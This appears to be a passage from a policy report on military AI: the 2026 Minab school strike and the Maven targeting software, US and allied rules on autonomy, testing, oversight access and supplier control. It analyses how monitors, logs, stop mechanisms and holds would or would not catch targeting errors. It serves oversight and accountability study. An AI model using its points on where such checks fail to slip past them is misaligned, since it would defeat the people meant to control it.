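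Stopping the missiles after launch would have been possible in principle. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target by satellite link during flight, though the accounts do not specify which version hit the school. A missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 41 minutes to cover 600 kilometres. But a crew would have used the link only if someone had discovered the error before impact. According to Torpey, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school, which was too late to redirect the missiles.

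### Who blames whom

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that the people who compiled the target list were at fault, because they had missed changes in satellite images and had overlooked public information or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than the current human-led systems. That may be true of software that searches the web and recent images, but the software in use reportedly recommended the site anyway. The argument therefore supports adding such a search to Maven more than it defends how the military used Maven.

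A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for maintaining the data or finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. This is a reasonable account of who had to maintain the database, but it leaves open whether users had good reason to believe that the software checked the data. That depends on the training, the manuals and the display.

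Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. On this view, the department is to blame regardless of the software it uses. Shanahan has also warned about relying too much on machine outputs, so he treats the two explanations as compatible.

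The officials Bloomberg interviewed also named several causes, including bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Their account is the most plausible, because the wrong label existed before Maven and only became dangerous when nobody questioned it. But the officials are anonymous, took part in the review and may want to shift blame from their own offices, and nobody can compare their statements with the full report.

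### What the UN mission concluded

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. The mission accused the US of aiming at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

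The mission accused the Americans of recklessness, meaning that they knew of a serious risk and went ahead without adequate checks. It did not conclude that they knew they were attacking a school. It called reliance on outdated intelligence part of the most likely explanation, citing civil society organisations that had reached the same view.

Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts of the mission's findings cited here do not include this. If it is correct, the planners also had a more recent report to verify, and correcting the old building record alone might not have prevented the strike.

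The evidence behind these findings is limited. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had no access to Iran and had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers the country's crackdown on protesters (UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026)). She said the findings captured only part of the violations. Satellite images, videos and missile fragments can establish what hit the school and whether it looked like a school, but not what appeared on a screen at Central Command.

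Legal commentators differ on how well the mission argued its case. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its conclusions convincing. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, considers the failure to take precautions so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk. Neither argument depends on why Maven ranked the site as it did. The legal test is whether people did everything feasible to verify the target, and a commander has the same duty to do so whether the recommendation came from software or a colleague.

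### What changed, and what remains unpublished

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or disqualifying facts, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

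A checker of this kind is promising because it would be useful even with a fairly high false alarm rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have the wrong label, and that the checker catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the correctly labelled ones. It would raise about 58 flags, about 50 of them false alarms. Four analysts could review them all in about five hours at 20 minutes per flag, which is a small burden compared with the harm of bombing eight wrong buildings.

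Staff would then be less likely to catch the two wrong targets it missed, because they would have good reason to believe that the software had checked them. The checker also has to search the right sources. One that searched only MIDB would not have found an inconsistency about Minab, but one that searched the 2019 tool or Google Maps probably would have. The public accounts do not specify which databases the new features can read or how many errors they have found or missed.

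The US had not published its investigation as of late September 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department was still investigating, and Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not answered publicly by September. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months. In June, Trump cited an investigation when he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, but he later said in a television interview that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

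### Which tools would have made a difference

The mechanisms in the earlier sections would have had very different effects on this strike.

| Mechanism | Could it have prevented the strike? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete decision log | No | It would have recorded the wrong label accurately |
| Link between the 2019 tool and MIDB | Probably | Planners would have seen the analyst's note beside the target |
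| Out-of-distribution monitor | No | A file describing a naval base looks like an ordinary target |
| Warning about old records and images | Possibly | It would have prompted a check, but someone still had to recognise the school |
| Explanation of the recommendation | Only with sources and dates | The software's reason could be accurate and still rest on a false fact |
| Stop button | No | Nobody who could have used it knew of the error in time |
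| Automatic hold on unverified targets | Probably | The strike could not have gone ahead without new evidence |

If Maven had displayed "IRGC naval facility" as its reason for recommending the site, that explanation could have described the software's calculation with complete accuracy, and it would have made the target look more legitimate. Investigators could rerun the recommendation and get the same result every time. To find the mistake, they would have to look outside the model and trace the word "naval" back to an entry that nobody had corrected.

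An automatic hold would have been the strongest of these protections because it does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. For example, the software could have blocked a fixed target from being sent to a weapon until an analyst had compared it with an image less than 90 days old and with one source outside the database. This rule would also have delayed many valid strikes. If 600 of 1,000 targets had lacked a recent image and each check took 20 minutes, the rule would have added 200 hours of work, or four hours for a team of 50. Commanders who wanted an overwhelming first day might have switched it off, just as pilots can switch off an automatic recovery system that interrupts them too often.

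A full log could still prevent later mistakes. It would show whether anyone vetted the site, which image they opened and how long they spent on it. It would also let Central Command find every other target that was based on a record of the same age, including those it had already struck.

No software change would have replaced the nine civilian-harm specialists missing from Central Command or created the targeting experts whom Shanahan could barely find in 2017. A better-connected database might have shown a planner the 2019 note just before the war, but the planner would still have needed time to read it and a commander willing to remove one building from the target list.

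## What defence rules require and who can check compliance

The Minab strike may not have broken any of the main American rules on autonomy in weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive is meant to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The officers who planned the strike intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was. The missiles apparently went where officers had aimed them, and the software that recommended the site was not a weapon.

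Even when a rule covers a system, it gives little protection unless someone can test whether the system complies and has the standing to object if it does not. The people who test, approve and use a military system usually all work for the same ministry.

### What the 2023 directive demands

The directive binds the department's own staff. It mainly requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force. It does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. A weapon that picks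 its own targets can comply if a commander used judgement in deciding where and when to launch it.

Designers must choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, with a display that gives feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that it meets these requirements and that someone is monitoring for changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures.

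The directive does not require a log of each engagement. It provides for collecting system data after the initial operational tests, as the department's test director orders, mainly so that testers can check later changes. It also sets no time limit for stopping a weapon. The closest it comes is its definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Testers can measure whether a weapon meets this standard only after someone has decided how much damage is unacceptable.

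The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data to correct faults. This is in tension with its rules that later changes must go through appropriate testing and that a weapon whose algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones may need a new senior review. If engineers retrain a detector overnight, every parameter may change while the program's design and purpose stay the same, and the directive gives no number or test for deciding whether that difference is substantial.

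### Which systems escape

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an unarmed drone that finds targets for other aircraft.

Some weapons must meet the design rules but are exempt from the senior review. These include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against fast or massed attacks, provided they target objects, not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify, although Patriot systems killed three allied airmen in 2003 after misclassifying their aircraft. The exemption makes sense for a ship with 12 seconds to react, but it removes a check from a type of weapon with a record of fatal errors. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for any weapon when there is an urgent military need.

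Whether the directive covers decision-support software depends on where the software runs. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that use autonomy to point out potential targets to operators or to prioritize selected targets. It therefore covers a target-ranking program built into a missile launcher, but probably not the same program running in a headquarters.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this leaves out the software where the important decisions are increasingly made. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven would still fall outside that definition as long as an officer approved each target. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven but perhaps also a program that schedules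 fuel deliveries. A more workable definition would cover software that proposes or ranks particular people or objects for attack. Tan, however, thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, though the department may have issued one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members may know more than the public does.

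The revision has to be consistent with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them as needed, which is close to governability. It does not mention explanation or traceability. An updated directive could keep the 2023 wording on both, but the memorandum does not require it to.

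The memorandum covers all AI used for national security, including decision support. It ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and a classified annex. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and associated guidance, including a framework that directed agencies to list and monitor their high-impact uses of AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, called this a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, accuses the memorandum of paying only lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The extent of the lost protection depends on the replacement policy, and part of the new rules will be secret.

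### Britain and Australia

Britain's detailed rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply to the Ministry of Defence's AI generally, so software is not exempt merely because it only advises. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", whereas the American directive requires appropriate human judgement. An officer who watches a system and can interrupt it exercises oversight, but may not have judged any particular target.

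Australia set out policy for military AI in March 2026, but soldiers also need procedures. An article on The Cove offers units five draft procedures to prompt work that the formal doctrine process had not yet released.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires Britain and Australia to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons too.

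| | US directive (2023) | British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Article 36 review (Britain and Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | System data after initial testing, as the test director orders | Enough to audit the systems or their outputs | No stated duty |
| Explanation | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | No stated duty, though reviewers must be able to foresee the weapon's effects |
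| Stopping | Procedures to deactivate functions, and an end to engagements that cannot stay within limits | Clearly defined means of control throughout the system's life | Only where the law of war makes it necessary |
| Who checks | The department's own officials, testers and lawyers | The ministry's own responsible officers | The state itself |
| What escapes | Cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and software outside a weapon | Little on paper | Arguably, software that only advises |

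Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software is a "means or method of warfare". A program that determines which buildings a force considers attacking affects the conduct of war more than many new rifles do, so there is a good case for reviewing it.

### Which demands a tester can measure

Some of the directive's demands translate directly into tests. Others use words for which nobody has agreed a measure.

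| Demand | How to test it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the intended time and area | Push the weapon towards its limits and count the violations | How many test runs are enough |
| Let operators deactivate functions | Time busy operators from the first warning to the stop | The longest acceptable delay |
| Give feedback on system status | Cause faults and see whether the display shows them | Faults that leave no trace in any signal |
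| Be understandable to trained operators | Ask operators to predict what the system will do next | The pass mark |
| Notice changes in environment and data | Introduce known changes, such as a new camera angle | Changes that nobody thought to test |
| Be explainable by relevant personnel | No agreed test | What they must explain, to whom and how accurately |

The last demand requires that *personnel* be able to explain the technology, so a programme could argue that it complies merely because its engineers can describe how neural networks learn. An investigator, however, would want them to explain why the detector flagged a particular tractor.

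A ministry could turn the stronger reading into a test using planted shortcuts. Testers could prepare 40 alerts, half caused by a vehicle's outline and half by its tracks, and ask the unit's engineers to identify the cause of each with their usual tools. Guessing would give about 20 right answers. If the engineers get 30 right, their true success rate is probably between 59% and 87%, and a contract could require at least 80% in a larger trial. The test would cover only known kinds of cause, but it would identify a team whose heat maps give it no useful information about them.

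The directive requires the department's research chief and AI chief to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles. More than three years later, that work seems far from finished. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the department's AI office counted completed tasks but had no metrics for whether responsible AI was being put into practice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). By April 2026 the office had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, or 55%, compared with the department's target of 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025.

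### Inspectors inside the department

The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four respondents found no requirements in their project that matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether there would be any. Monitoring was therefore not a condition of those three projects. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 uses that officials had counted in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The answers also date from mid-2025, before the department was told to move faster under a new strategy.

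Staffing limits what internal inspectors can do. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. According to GAO, the AI chief has reported to the research chief since August 2025, instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defence. This places the office that oversees AI below the official in charge of developing new technology. The test director's office, which approves operational test plans for major weapons, lost about half its staff in a 2025 reorganisation.

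Legal reviewers depend on these testers. A lawyer can determine from a few measurements whether a bomb's blast is too wide to use in a town. To judge whether a trained detector can tell soldiers from civilians, the lawyer needs its error rates for each kind of place where the force will use it. If the tests covered only desert, the review can approve the weapon only for desert. Commanders then need to know about that restriction, but they may not have clearance to read the review.

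Investigators inside a force have the best formal access, but even with full clearance they cannot examine records that nobody saved. A supplier may also withhold its training data as a trade secret unless the contract gives investigators a right to it.

### Congress, courts, allies and the public

Outsiders have less access at each step. Congress can summon officials, control budgets and send auditors, and the GAO review shows how much a determined auditor can learn. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the responsible AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). But auditors who examine procedures and staffing do not test a detector, and few members of Congress have staff with both the clearance and the skill to test one.

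American courts see even less, because they have often declined to judge decisions to use force abroad. In 2010, for example, an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over the 1998 missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court established in 1953 in a case about a bomber crash that had killed three civilian engineers. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused because the aircraft had carried secret equipment. The judges accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it described poor maintenance but contained almost nothing about the equipment.

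Other courts have partly overcome this problem. In Britain, a judge can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a lawyer with security clearance argues for the excluded party. The lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party, so a family would struggle to contest a claim about what an operator's screen showed.

Allies that fight with the same equipment may be unable to inspect it. In 2009 an American official told Reuters that none of the countries helping to develop the F-35 fighter would receive its software source code. Trained models are even harder to inspect, because an ally would need the training data and test results as well as the program. If a coalition aircraft strikes the wrong building using another country's target recommendation, the pilot's government may have to answer for the strike without being able to examine how the recommendation was made.

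The public mostly learns whether rules exist, not how officials apply them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss its reviews of autonomous weapons, and Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had declined to tell campaigners how it had used the review process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have rejected several weapons or never held a review.

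### Inspection that keeps secrets

Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy. They have to hide the conditions that trigger an automatic stop and the weaknesses of a detector. An enemy who knew that a detector fails in snow, for example, could move vehicles during snowfall. Test images can also reveal what a satellite is able to see.

The reasons for secrecy apply to some facts much more than others. An enemy would gain little from knowing how many weapons officials reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver last year. A ministry could therefore disclose information in tiers.

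| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of reviews, refusals, waivers and serious incidents | Every year |
| Legislative committees | Each system's purpose, known weaknesses and error rates | Before fielding and after major changes |
| A few senior legislators | Cases too sensitive for the full committees | Within days |
| Cleared technical inspectors | Logs, model files and permission to run experiments | On demand |

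American law already contains parts of this arrangement, in rules that require notice or reports but do not give anyone the right to run the model. The department must, within 48 hours, tell the defence committees about certain lethal operations outside declared war zones, and a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. A law passed in 2024 also requires yearly reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

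Oversight by security-cleared inspectors has worked in a related field, surveillance. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, examines how the intelligence agencies use surveillance and publishes an annual report with the secret details removed. A similar body for military AI would need engineers and its own computers. Its appointments and budget would also need to be independent of the defence ministry, because even inspectors with full access may be slow to criticise the ministry if they depend on it for their next post. The public would still have to trust the inspectors' summary, but that is easier than trusting a summary from the programme itself.

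### What suppliers know and control

When armed forces use a commercial model, the company that trained it becomes an additional inspector, though they did not choose it for that role. The company knows more than its military customer about the training data, the tests the model failed and the behaviour that later training was supposed to remove. It may also be able to change the model or restrict its use.

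This became an open conflict in early 2026. In January the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and its new strategy redefined responsible AI to favour models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was using, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against an American technology firm. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

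Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The department argued that the law and the chain of command determine what the military may do, and that a contractor should not have a veto. The June memorandum made that position policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

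Both sides had a point. A commander cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw halfway through. Companies also answer to their owners, and another supplier might set different limits or drop them to win a contract. But the company was probably better placed than the department to judge how often its model failed. The directive's own tests could have settled whether the model was reliable, but officials can waive the review, and they were about to rewrite the directive.

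Permission and physical control were also confused in the dispute. A contract clause that forbids a use does not enable the company to stop it. If the model runs on an isolated government network, the company may be unable to see what soldiers ask it or switch it off. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company could do both, whatever the contract allows.

The memorandum would help investigators by barring suppliers from materially changing a model that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a force enforces this rule, it will at least know when its model changed, and it can keep the old version for a replay. But neither this rule nor "any lawful use" gives the force access to training data, internal values or the supplier's own test results. A contract could require the company to report newly discovered failures within days, preserve every version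 it delivers and let investigators experiment. Suppliers might hesitate to report a weakness if they could lose contracts because officials mistook the warning for a refusal, so such a clause should protect companies that report.

Purchasing offices rarely start with this knowledge. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies, including the Defense Department, to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. A shared record of which contract terms had given investigators access would be a useful start. CSIS wants the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that "CEO-level decisions" cannot interrupt it. Ownership would settle who controls the software, but the military would still have to work out why an opaque model selected a target.

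### The defence bill and international commitments

Congress could replace some of these policies with law. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and these provisions could be changed or dropped before it passes.

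The planning clause matters most for systems like Maven, because it applies whether or not the software is a weapon. But the bill does not define the judgement it requires, so officials could claim that an officer who approved each target in four seconds had complied. The reporting duties are more specific and would be easier to enforce. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the new revision, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he also saw an opportunity for Congress to put human decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy could be out of date within six months, which is an argument for laws that require evidence without specifying the techniques.

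International rules are weaker. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and three voted against, but such resolutions are not binding. The main negotiations, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

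More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Under it, states should use methods and data that their own defence personnel can audit, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system. It covers decision support as well as weapons, so on paper it applies to software that the American directive leaves out. It is not legally binding, and it gives no state the right to inspect another's systems.
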